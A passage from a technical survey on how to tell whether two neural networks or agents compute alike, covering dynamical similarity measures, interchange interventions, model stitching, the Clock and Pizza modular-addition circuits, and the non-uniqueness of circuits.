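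The results are more positive for two restricted types of transducer. In a predictive transducer, the current state, action and output together determine the next state. Recurrent agents are predictive in this sense if their inputs include their actions and observations, because their update rule is deterministic. In a linear transducer, the states are vectors, and each action-output pair acts on them as a linear map. The vectors can have negative entries, so the entries need not be probabilities of being in particular states.

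Cifuentes gives a theorem about linear transducers for target behaviours that need only finitely many dimensions. If another behaviour is within a small enough distance ε of the target, its smallest linear transducer has an approximate homomorphism to the target's smallest linear transducer, with an error of at most Γε, where Γ depends only on the target. A similar theorem holds for predictive transducers if their states are sufficiently easy to tell apart. The linear theorem doesn't cover unlimited coin tossing with an unknown bias, because that behaviour needs infinitely many dimensions.

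Both theorems concern minimal machines, and the trained networks of Mikulik and colleagues probably weren't minimal. Two networks that behave almost alike could therefore contain nearly the same minimal machine and still differ in everything else they store. A large Γ would also make the guarantee weak in practice. The theorems apply to neural networks only if the networks' hidden layers contain such machines. Cifuentes cites experiments that partly found predictive transducers in hidden layers, but knows of none that found linear ones.

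### Dynamical similarity analysis

Researchers who compare many networks usually want one number for each pair. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a distance between the rules by which two networks' activity changes. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, used it to measure how much networks trained on the same task differ inside. Huang and colleagues computed it in four steps:

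1. Record each network's hidden states during the task, and keep enough directions of variation to cover 99% of the variance.
2. Join each state to the states from the preceding steps, making one longer vector. The added history helps a linear model to describe nonlinear changes.
3. Find the matrix *A* that best predicts the next long vector from the current one.
4. Rotate or reflect one network's matrix to match the other's as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference.

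The distance is

DSA(*A*₁, *A*₂) = min over *Q* of ‖*A*₁ − *QA*₂*Q*⁻¹‖

where *Q* is any rotation or reflection.

The table compares a two-neuron network with three variants. In the original network, the first neuron keeps its value forever, and the second loses half its value at each step. This network is already linear, so it needs no added history, and its matrix has 1 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

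| Variant | Same process in different coordinates? | DSA distance |
|---|---|---|
| The first neuron's activity is ten times larger | Yes | 0 |
| The first neuron holds the sum of the two original values | Yes | 0.38 |
| The first neuron keeps only 95% of its value at each step | No | 0.05 |

The stretch in the first row can change CKA and RSA, but it has no effect on DSA here because each neuron still follows the same rule. The second variant also contains the same process, because subtracting one neuron from the other recovers the original values. But no rotation or reflection undoes this mixing, so DSA gives a distance of 0.38. The third variant gradually loses its input, with only 36% left after 20 steps, yet its DSA distance from the original is much smaller.

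*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that this problem is general. It counts two systems as performing the same computation if they are conjugate, meaning that a one-to-one relabelling *h* turns each state *x* of the first system into a state of the second, and *h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)), where *f* and *g* are the update rules of the first and second systems. This condition resembles the transition condition for simulation, but it requires the map to be reversible and places no requirement on outputs. It describes systems that run without inputs, whereas an agent's next state depends on what it observes.

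DSA can give a large distance between conjugate systems because the correct relabelling of the states may not correspond to a rotation or reflection. It can also give a small distance between systems that aren't conjugate, because many rotations don't correspond to any relabelling. Godara and colleagues point to known systems where this second error occurs even with exact, infinite-dimensional descriptions, so more data wouldn't remove it. They conclude that one can't tell from a DSA distance, small or large, whether two systems perform the same computation.

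Godara and colleagues' alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), searches only through alignments that come from a relabelling of the states. They tested it on ten versions of the logistic map, a formula that repeatedly replaces a number *x* with *kx*(1 − *x*). At *k* = 2 the number settles to a fixed value, while at *k* = 4 it changes chaotically. They replaced every *x* with *x* + θ sin(π*x*), which relabels the states without changing the process. CSA identified the relabelled systems as equivalent to the originals, but DSA did not.

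The test favoured CSA because Godara and colleagues gave it a family of relabellings that included the correct one. Nobody has such a family for two trained agents, whose states may contain hundreds of numbers instead of one. Godara and colleagues suggest using invertible neural networks to search for the relabelling in larger systems.

### How much separately trained networks differ

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks trained with identical settings can solve the same task with qualitatively different dynamics. The paper reduced each network's dynamics to a simpler form, which sorted the networks into a handful of classes. A network's activity on the training inputs only partly predicted its class.

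Other small networks show similar variety. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), only some of the trained networks stored numbers in the timing of oscillations. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss function. In most runs, though, the neurons that produce the slow theta rhythm were relatively independent. Studying a single network could not have shown that this feature was common while others varied.

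To find out what controls the variety, Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 for each combination of task and settings. The networks had to do one of four things:

- remember the latest signal on each of several channels (the flip-flop task);
- compare two pulses separated by a delay;
- generate sine waves of given frequencies;
- track a position from speed and direction.

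Training stopped soon after a network reached a fixed error threshold, so networks trained on the same task had similar errors. The standard deviation of the final training error was at most 18% of the mean in any group.

Huang and colleagues call the remaining variation "degeneracy" and measure it at three levels. For dynamics, they average the DSA distance over all pairs of networks. For weights, they reorder one network's neurons to best match the other's, then measure the difference between their recurrent weights. For behaviour, they double the trial length (or the delay, in the comparison task) and calculate the standard deviation of the networks' errors.

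The behavioural measure is looser than behavioural equivalence because it compares average errors instead of individual outputs, but it does test the networks on conditions absent from their training.

To check that the DSA distances weren't just noise, Huang and colleagues split each network's recorded activity in two and compared the halves. The 95% interval for the distance between halves was 0.011 to 0.013 in the simplest flip-flop task and 0.057 to 0.102 in the simplest sine-wave task. Distances between different networks were about ten times larger on average. The fitted dynamics therefore differ by more than sampling noise, but this doesn't show that the networks compute differently. Two halves of one network's activity share coordinates, so the check can't detect differences that come only from the choice of coordinates.

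Four factors changed how much the networks varied:

| What increases | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Network size | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Regularisation | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The researchers made tasks more complex by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second answer. Feature learning is how much a network's internal activity changes during training, rather than relying on the random features the network started with. The regularisation penalised weight matrices for having many independent directions or many nonzero weights.

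Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics but less similar weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting features are not enough for a hard task, so training has to move the weights further from their starting values, and networks with different starting weights can end up further apart. To test this, they varied the strength of feature learning while keeping the task the same. Stronger feature learning also made the dynamics more similar and the weights less similar.

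But it also made the networks' errors vary more on trials longer than those in training, so in this case similar dynamics on familiar inputs were not a reliable sign of similar performance on new ones. The average error on longer trials also rose in three of the four tasks, and Huang and colleagues think the networks may have overfitted the training data.

Larger networks tend to do less feature learning under ordinary training, so to test the effect of network size, Huang and colleagues also scaled the weights and learning rates to keep feature learning roughly constant. With this scaling, larger networks had more similar dynamics, weights and errors. Without it, the largest flip-flop networks did much less feature learning, and their dynamics varied more.

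The results support the contravariance principle for dynamics, since harder tasks led to more similar solutions. They are also consistent with the objection by Theiss and colleagues that larger networks have more ways to implement the same function, because that objection concerns all the networks that could compute a function, and Huang and colleagues measured only networks produced by training.

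Huang and colleagues also compared the geometry of the networks' activity using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which finds correlated directions in two sets of activity and ignores the order of the time steps. The four factors did not consistently change SVCCA scores in the way they changed DSA scores. A researcher who used only a geometry score could therefore reach a different conclusion about which settings make networks alike.

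Two further checks suggest the trends for dynamics and weights aren't limited to the original networks. All four factors had the same effects when networks learned to predict a chaotic system. Task complexity also had the same effects in gated networks, though Huang and colleagues tested these only on sine waves.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Separately trained networks may agree because a task has only one good solution, or because ordinary training keeps finding the same one. To distinguish these possibilities, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks to avoid previously found solutions in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*.

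In one of their tasks, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue that indicates which one to add up. The researchers trained 40 ordinary networks, one for each combination of ten seeds and four scales of starting weights. For each cue, all 40 stored the running total as a position along a separate line of fixed points, which are states where the activity stays constant if the input doesn't change.

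Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network with an extra penalty:

loss = task error + λ × *S*(new, old)

Here *S* is the linear predictivity from the new network to the old one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Before calculating *S*, the researchers removed the part of each network's activity that directly drives the output, because two networks that solve the task must share that part. Each further network can be penalised for similarity to all the earlier ones.

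The direction of prediction matters when penalizing a new network for resembling an old one. Suppose the new network copies the old solution exactly and adds a lot of irrelevant activity. RSA, CKA and the score for predicting the new network from the old can then all fall close to zero, so a network could avoid a penalty on any of them without finding a new solution. But the new network's activity still predicts the old network's perfectly, so a penalty on that score detects the copy.

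Under this penalty, networks developed oscillating activity. They encoded the cue in the shape of the activity's path, whereas ordinary networks encoded it in the region where the activity stayed. The new networks no longer used fixed points to store the running total. Their DSA distance from the ordinary networks was far larger than the distances among the ordinary networks. Their signals were also harder to decode with linear probes, especially the signal they were supposed to ignore. Across three tasks, the new networks sometimes outperformed the ordinary ones in difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

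So the 40 ordinary networks had reached similar solutions even though the task allowed others. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026), Qian and Pehlevan explain why training might produce one solution rather than another. Their linear network receives a number as a brief pulse and has to output it after a delay τ. Its output at all other times is unconstrained.

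One solution is to hold the number in a steady state. Another is to pass a weak signal along a chain of neurons, amplifying it at each link so that it reaches the output at the right time. The table compares simplified versions of both solutions, with an input of 1 and an output after three steps. In the chain, successive neurons have activities of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

| | One neuron that holds the number | Chain of three neurons |
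|---|---|---|
| Total squared activity | 3 | 1.01 |
| Total squared input and recurrent weights | 2 | 200 |
| Change in output if the first neuron is off by 0.01 at the first step | 0.01 | 1 |

Holding the number needs only small weights, while the chain needs only a little activity. Qian and Pehlevan prove that the solution with the smallest weights uses a single direction of activity. For delays of at least one time unit (the time scale on which activity fades without recurrent input), this solution holds the number almost indefinitely. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a similar solution.

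If only activity is penalized, the best solutions use many neurons. With *N* neurons, the activity penalty is at least τ/*N*, and a suitable chain achieves about πτ/*N*, so doubling the number of neurons roughly halves the penalty. When weights also carry a small penalty λ, the best chain length in a simplified calculation scales as λ^(−1/4). Reducing λ by a factor of 16 therefore doubles the length of the chain.

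In the three-neuron chain, the last neuron accounts for 99% of the squared activity, but at the first step only the first neuron can affect the answer. A researcher who kept only the directions with the most variance would discard the activity that matters most at that step. Qian and Pehlevan found the same mismatch between variance and effect on the answer in the networks they optimised for low activity. This makes it riskier to replace activity in the low-variance directions with its average, as Mikulik and colleagues did, although nobody has shown that their LSTMs work like chains.

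Low activity also makes a network more sensitive to noise. Let *E*ₓ be the total squared activity for an input of 1, and let *E*_q measure how strongly random disturbances to the neurons affect the output. Qian and Pehlevan prove that

*E*ₓ*E*_q ≥ τ²

The proof relies on the stored number arriving at its full size. At every moment before the output, each neuron's activity times its influence on the output, summed over all neurons, must equal 1. In the chain, the first neuron has an activity of 0.01 and an influence of 100. Less activity therefore requires more influence, which amplifies errors. In the feedforward networks of Braun and colleagues, by contrast, low activity and small readout weights together made the networks robust to noise in the weights. Here, the noise disturbs the activity itself at every moment.

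Nonlinear networks had a similar trade-off. Qian and Pehlevan trained them to remember either +1 or −1 and output it during a short window. When the penalty on large weights was high, the networks stored the two values in separate stable states. Below a critical penalty, these states disappeared, and the networks instead used precisely timed bursts of activity that were more sensitive to noise.

These networks match in behaviour only during the window in which their output is checked. A network that holds its answer and one that produces it in a brief burst give the same output during that window, but they can give very different outputs at other times. Requiring an agent to act at every step rules out some of these solutions, and the remaining ones may be more alike.

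## Testing by intervention whether two agents compute alike

Probes, geometry scores and DSA all analyse recordings of an agent's activity, so they can't show whether the agent's choices depend on the information in it. In Agent C, the coin predictor with two copies of its counts, a probe reads both copies equally well, but changing them one at a time shows that only the second affects the prediction.

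### Ablation, patching and interchange

The simplest intervention is ablation, which usually means setting part of the network's activity to zero or to its average. This can push the network into a state it would never reach on its own. For example, zeroing only the number of tosses in Agent A after heads-tails-heads (HTH) changes its state to (2, 0), and its rule then gives (2 + 1)/(0 + 2) = 3/2, which isn't a probability. The output changes partly because two heads in no tosses is impossible. Activation patching reduces this problem by replacing the activity with a value the same network produced in another run, although that value may still clash with the rest of the state.

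In an interchange intervention, the researcher applies a patch and compares the result with the prediction of a hypothesised algorithm. A small circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) can illustrate the procedure. The circuit has four binary inputs. One gate checks whether the first two match, another checks whether the last two match, and the circuit outputs "yes" if both checks give the same result.

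Suppose a network gives the circuit's answer on all 16 inputs, and its first hidden layer has four neurons: [*x*₁ − *x*₂]₊, [*x*₂ − *x*₁]₊, [*x*₃ − *x*₄]₊ and [*x*₄ − *x*₃]₊. The hypothesis is that the first two neurons hold the result of the first check, with two zeros meaning "match". One trial goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, (0, 1, 1, 1). Only the last pair matches, so the answer is "no". The hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 0).
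2. Run it on a source input, (1, 1, 0, 1). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is again "no". The hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1). Save the first two values.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the first two neurons with the saved values. The hidden layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), and the later layers finish the computation.
4. Make the same swap in the circuit. Both checks now say "match", so the circuit predicts "yes".
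5. Compare the network's answer with this prediction.

The network answers "yes", because the swap leaves its hidden layer at (0, 0, 0, 0), the same values it has for inputs such as (0, 0, 0, 0), where both pairs match. Both original runs gave "no", so the network can't have passed by repeating either answer. If the hypothesis had placed the first check in the first neuron alone, the swap would have replaced a 0 with a 0, and the network would still have answered "no" and failed the trial.

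Interchange accuracy is the share of trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. It needs a baseline, because many swaps shouldn't change the answer. With random inputs, swapping the first check changes the circuit's answer only half the time, so a neuron with no influence would score 50%.

Causal abstraction extends this test from a sample of trials to a whole set of interventions. Let *L* be the network and *H* the algorithm. A map τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's variables, and a map ω translates each intervention *i* on the network into one on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues require that

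τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(ᵢ))

for every intervention in the set. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result has to give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. The algorithm may leave out parts of the network. In Geiger and colleagues' own example of a network that implements the circuit, a whole hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

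Two agents can count as mechanistically equivalent at the level of a given algorithm if that algorithm is a causal abstraction of both. High interchange accuracy supports this claim, but other algorithms could also pass the same test.

### Variables spread over several neurons

Swapping individual neurons can fail even when the hypothesis is right. Suppose another coin agent has two neurons, one that stores the number of heads plus the number of tails and one that stores the number of heads minus the number of tails. Its state is (3, 1) after HTH and (3, −3) after TTT. A researcher wants to replace the number of heads in the first run with the number from the second, leaving the number of tails at 1. With 0 heads and 1 tail, Laplace's rule gives a probability of heads of (0 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 1/3.

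Swapping the first neuron changes nothing, because it is 3 in both runs. Swapping the second gives (3, −3) and a prediction of 1/5. But if the researcher rotates the axes by 45°, heads and tails lie along separate directions. Swapping only the value along the heads direction gives (1, −1), and the agent correctly predicts 1/3.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation, *Q*, while keeping the network's own weights fixed. It rotates the base and source activity, swaps some coordinates and rotates back:

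*h*_new = *Q*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Qh*_base + *DQh*_source]

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *D* has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to swap and zeros everywhere else. The researcher trains *Q* on one set of interventions and measures interchange accuracy on another.

### Model stitching and its false positives

To compare two agents directly, a researcher can learn a map from one agent's activity to the other's, transplant a state and see whether the behaviour follows. Model stitching, which Almudévar and Ortega used on image classifiers, does this with whole layers, joining the early layers of network *f* to the later layers of network *g* through a learned map *T*:

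stitched network = *g*_late ∘ *T* ∘ *f*_early

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls *f* the source and *g* the receiver, and compares the stitched network's performance with the receiver's. Task loss matching, a common method, trains *T* to make the stitched network do the task well.

The map can learn part of the task, so *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires it to be flexible enough to connect different representations without giving the stitched network more capacity than its two halves had together. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control. Any success there measures how much the map has learned for itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) warns that choosing which maps to allow is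 harder when the two architectures differ.

Even a simple map can succeed between agents that work differently. If Agent A stores counts and Agent B stores the whole sequence, a map from A to B could turn (2, 3), meaning two heads in three tosses, into HHT, whatever the real order was. Agent B would count the heads and tosses, predict 3/5, and keep predicting correctly as further tosses arrived. Stitching from B to A also works, because the sequence determines the counts. The score would be perfect in both directions, although only B stores the order of the tosses.

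Stitching can also use information that the source agent doesn't use. A map from Agent C to Agent A could read C's unused first copy, so a successful stitch wouldn't show that C uses those numbers.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) cites two examples of unreliable stitching. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that later layers could transfer behaviour however far they were from the receiving layer, and Smith and colleagues (2025) successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks. Grant explains that the stitching map needs to produce only one adequate state for each behaviour, so it can ignore the variety of states that the receiver normally uses.

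### Transplants between networks that count

Grant's alternative, model alignment search (MAS), combines stitching with DAS. It learns a separate rotation for each network and swaps only the coordinates that are supposed to carry the relevant information. Training includes swaps between the networks in both directions and swaps within each network, which discourage the use of idle activity. Grant reports interchange accuracy for the worst direction, so a map that works only one way can't score high.

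The main experiments used small networks that track numbers. In one task, the network sees between 1 and 20 objects and then a trigger, and must produce the same number of responses followed by an end symbol. Grant trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) and two-layer transformers until they were over 99.99% accurate.

Transplants between GRUs with different seeds transferred the behaviour, both for the hidden states and for the embeddings (the vectors that represent each input symbol). The embeddings had scored low on RSA, which Grant attributes partly to rank correlation, because the ordinary correlation was close to its maximum.

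GRUs and transformers that behaved alike showed the opposite mismatch. RSA and CKA suggested some similarity between their hidden states, but transplants had low interchange accuracy. Earlier work had found that transformers recompute the number at each step from the symbols they have seen, whereas a GRU has to carry it forward in its hidden state. Overwriting a transformer's state at one step therefore doesn't give it a new number to use at the next. These transplants changed only a single step, though, and changing the activity at every earlier step might work better.

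Grant also compared GRUs trained to give the number of objects modulo 4 with GRUs trained to round it to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS showed that each network fitted an algorithm with a single number variable. Transplanting that variable between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than swapping it within one network. This suggests that although both networks represent the number of objects, the tasks led them to encode it differently.

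Ordinary stitching was too lenient in these experiments as well. It worked almost perfectly when the map passed only two dimensions of activity, while DAS and MAS needed about four. MAS can't guarantee that the swapped coordinates are free of irrelevant activity, so it reduces the false positives of stitching but doesn't eliminate them. Grant also trained only two seeds for most comparisons.

### The Clock and the Pizza

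Modular addition takes the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks trained on this task are the best-known case of networks that have the same inputs, outputs and features, but researchers dispute their circuitry.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Many of them placed the numbers on circles, with each number *a* at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). Nanda and colleagues had already described a way to add numbers in this form, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles, using identities such as

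cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

It then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the correct sum.

The other algorithm, the Pizza, averages the two points instead. On a clock face, 1 and 3 are at 30° and 90°, so their midpoint is at 60°. Doubling this angle gives 120°, the position of 4. For 8 + 8, the midpoint is at 240°, and doubling gives 480°, which is also the position of 4. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network can identify this line using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons.

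The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. More generally, the midpoint is close to the centre whenever the two numbers are nearly opposite. The Pizza's score for an answer therefore has an extra factor:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

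Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* is the cosine similarity between how the output responds to small changes in the first number's vector and how it responds to small changes in the second's. It should be 1 for the Pizza, where only the sum of the vectors matters, and lower for the Clock, where the response to one vector depends on the other. *Distance irrelevance* is the average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs of numbers the same distance apart, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is low if the distance between the numbers largely determines the score, as in the Pizza.

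They also removed everything from the vectors except selected circles. The table compares a typical network of each kind. The Pizza network had constant attention, meaning each position passed on information with the same fixed weight, while the Clock network learned these weights.

| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
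| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When only one circle remained, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for numbers at certain distances from each other, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's outputs, but the Clock formula still explained 75%, so a fairly good fit to a formula doesn't show that a network uses that algorithm.

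Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. All the networks in this comparison reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, so accuracy couldn't have revealed the switch.

The two algorithms don't cover every solution. Only 34% of the perfectly accurate one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and some of those appeared to be hybrids. The account of the Pizza algorithm was also incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues ran every input through the relevant layers to confirm that the layers double the angle, but didn't explain how they do it.

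### One family of algorithms

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* later argued that the two algorithms are less different than they seem, because both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to a range of possible answers on one circle, and combining several circles leaves only the correct answer. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

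The researchers tested this description by replacing the activity of neurons with fitted sine waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of settings and architectures, although transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer. According to the paper, Clock and Pizza circuits may still differ in their details, just as two programs can use the same search algorithm with different data structures.

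Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training. They start from the finding that a neuron in the first layer after attention computes roughly

cos(*wa* + φ₁) + cos(*wb* + φ₂)

before its nonlinearity. If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron of a group, the group's activity depends on only two numbers, cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, apart from a factor of two, and together they fill a disc. If φ₁ and φ₂ are independent, the activity keeps four numbers and forms a torus (the surface of a ring).

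Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network from Zhong and colleagues' collection. In both, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the activity of a group of neurons, and that activity formed a disc. Both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which had been the distinguishing feature of Pizza networks.

They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. They compared these records using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.024 between networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention. Simpler networks that add the two vectors without attention differed more, with a discrepancy of 0.097 from constant attention and 0.124 from learned attention. All these differences were statistically significant,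 so the networks are not identical in this respect, though they are very similar.

This is strong evidence that the two types of network have nearly the same geometry in that layer, but weaker evidence that they reach it by the same steps, because most of these comparisons use recorded activity. It can also be consistent with the difference in gradients. A small change to a number's vector produces a vector that belongs to no number, so two networks could have the same activity for all 3,481 real pairs and still respond differently to such changes. Transplanting one circle's activity between the two types of network would test more directly whether their later layers use it in the same way.

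Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also include the torus in the same family, since a linear map can flatten it into the disc. This grouping is looser than representational equivalence. The disc gives the same activity for 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, so a probe on that layer could recover which number came first from the torus but not from the disc. The networks may share an abstract algorithm, but they don't encode the same information at that layer.

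### Maze and Sokoban agents

Experiments on agents trained by reinforcement learning have usually examined one agent at a time, but they show how much an intervention can reveal beyond what a probe does.

In the maze game Heist, an agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. In one trained agent, linear probes on the fourth layer identified the current target with 97.6% accuracy. The layer has 32 channels, each a grid of numbers that correspond to places in the maze.

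The researchers intervened on the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Without intervention, the agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer made it go for the green key first in 94%. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key first in 52%. The agent could still navigate, but such large, uniform changes may affect its choice through a mechanism that it doesn't normally use.

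In another test, the researchers set the activity to zero only in the grid positions for three of the arms. Zero is within the normal range for this activity, so the change was less artificial. The agent always went to the remaining arm. When the researchers moved the objects around, the agent still avoided those three arms, whichever objects were there. The probes had suggested that the network identifies the target object. This test showed that the activity also marks which places to visit.

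Mini and colleagues studied an earlier maze agent whose only goal was a piece of cheese. It had channels dedicated to that goal, and they could redirect the agent by changing those channels. The Heist agent instead reused the same channels for different objects. The two agents played different games and had different architectures, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference in how they used channels. Most of the Heist results also come from a single checkpoint of one agent.

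Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to read planned movements of the agent and the boxes from a recurrent agent's activity. Changing that activity along the directions the probes had found steered the agent onto different routes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar network. It traced plans to channels for particular directions of movement, and found learned filters that extend a path forwards and backwards. Both papers compare the process to a search from both ends of a route. This agreement suggests a shared mechanism, but transplanting a plan from one agent to another would test that more directly.

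### Neurons, subspaces and the choice of parts

Every intervention requires deciding what counts as a part. In the coin agent whose two neurons store heads plus tails and heads minus tails, ablating either neuron disturbs the counts of both heads and tails. Someone who compared agents neuron by neuron might conclude that this agent has no separate count of heads, although rotating the two neurons' activations by 45° reveals one.

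Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this pattern in recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks. Their main comparison used two of these tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. They looked for a double dissociation, in which disabling one part of the network harms only the first task and disabling another part harms only the second.

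They divided the activity in increasingly flexible ways: by neuron, by directions after a rotation, and by directions after an invertible linear map with a limit on how much it could distort the activity. They trained the rotation or map so that each resulting subspace was enough for its task, then set each subspace to zero at every time step to test whether the network itself needed it. The table shows their index of double dissociation, which accounts for both the intended damage and any damage to the other task.

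| Division of the activity | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The neurons in each network apply a nonlinear function, either softplus, whose output is never negative, or tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the tanh score only to 0.08, so the original assignment wasn't the main reason the score was low.

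Someone comparing neurons would therefore conclude that only the softplus networks keep the two tasks apart, but comparing subspaces reveals some separation in both kinds of network, though less in the tanh networks. These results cover only one pair of tasks, and they don't show that the two kinds of network perform either task in the same way. To show that, a researcher would have to transplant the subspace for one task between networks and check that only that task is affected.

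More flexible divisions can reveal parts that are not visible in individual neurons, but they can also erase real differences between algorithms. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of their matching circuit that also checks the first pair, but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and never checks the last pair separately. The first check and the final answer still determine the missing check, because the last pair matches exactly when they agree. A one-to-one recoding therefore turns the variables of one circuit into those of the other.

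Under this recoding, setting the first check to "no" in the original circuit corresponds to replacing several functions at once in the variant. The two circuits compute alike if those replacements count as a single intervention, but not if researchers may change only one of the variant's own variables at a time.

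## Why a match between circuits is hard to establish

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim is enough to produce a given behaviour. To compare two agents by their circuits, they have to find a circuit in each. But a network can contain several circuits for the same behaviour, and a single circuit can fit more than one algorithm.

### Several circuits in one network

The difference network and the sum network each solve the XOR task with two neurons. Suppose a third network contains the neurons of both and averages their outputs:

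½[*x*₁ − *x*₂]₊ + ½[*x*₂ − *x*₁]₊ + ½[*x*₁ + *x*₂]₊ − [*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1]₊

It answers 1 if this total is above 0.25. There are 16 ways to choose which of the four neurons to keep and which to set to zero, and six of them still give the right answer for all four inputs. Two of these six are minimal, meaning that removing any remaining neuron causes an error. One keeps only the first two neurons and the other only the last two, so they share no neurons.

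Removing one neuron at a time would not reveal this. The network still works if any one of the first three neurons is removed, but it fails without the fourth, because nothing then corrects the third neuron's output for the input (1, 1). Yet one of the two minimal circuits doesn't include the fourth neuron.

The circuit made of the first two neurons also fits several algorithms. These neurons are never active together, so the last step could be "answer 1 if at least one is active" or "answer 1 if exactly one is active". A researcher can also choose, for each neuron, whether activity stands for "true" or "false", which gives four labellings with two possible last steps each, or eight algorithms. An intervention rules out half of them. If the researcher runs the input (1, 0) and overwrites the second neuron with its value from (0, 1), both neurons are active and the circuit answers 1, which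 contradicts "exactly one". No intervention can distinguish the remaining four, because they differ only in how they label the same values. Whether they count as four algorithms or one depends on the level of description.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria for explaining a network guarantee a unique explanation. Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret it, or start from candidate algorithms and look for them in the network. According to Sun and Toneva, Méloux and colleagues showed that neither strategy guarantees a unique answer, because algorithms and circuits are related many-to-many.

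*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports when small networks trained on Boolean tasks such as XOR contain several equivalent circuits. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparse networks correlated only weakly with uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits.

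The number of circuits depends heavily on whether they must be minimal. Adding ten idle neurons to the four-neuron network would raise the number of working selections from six to 6,144, but the number of minimal circuits would stay at two.

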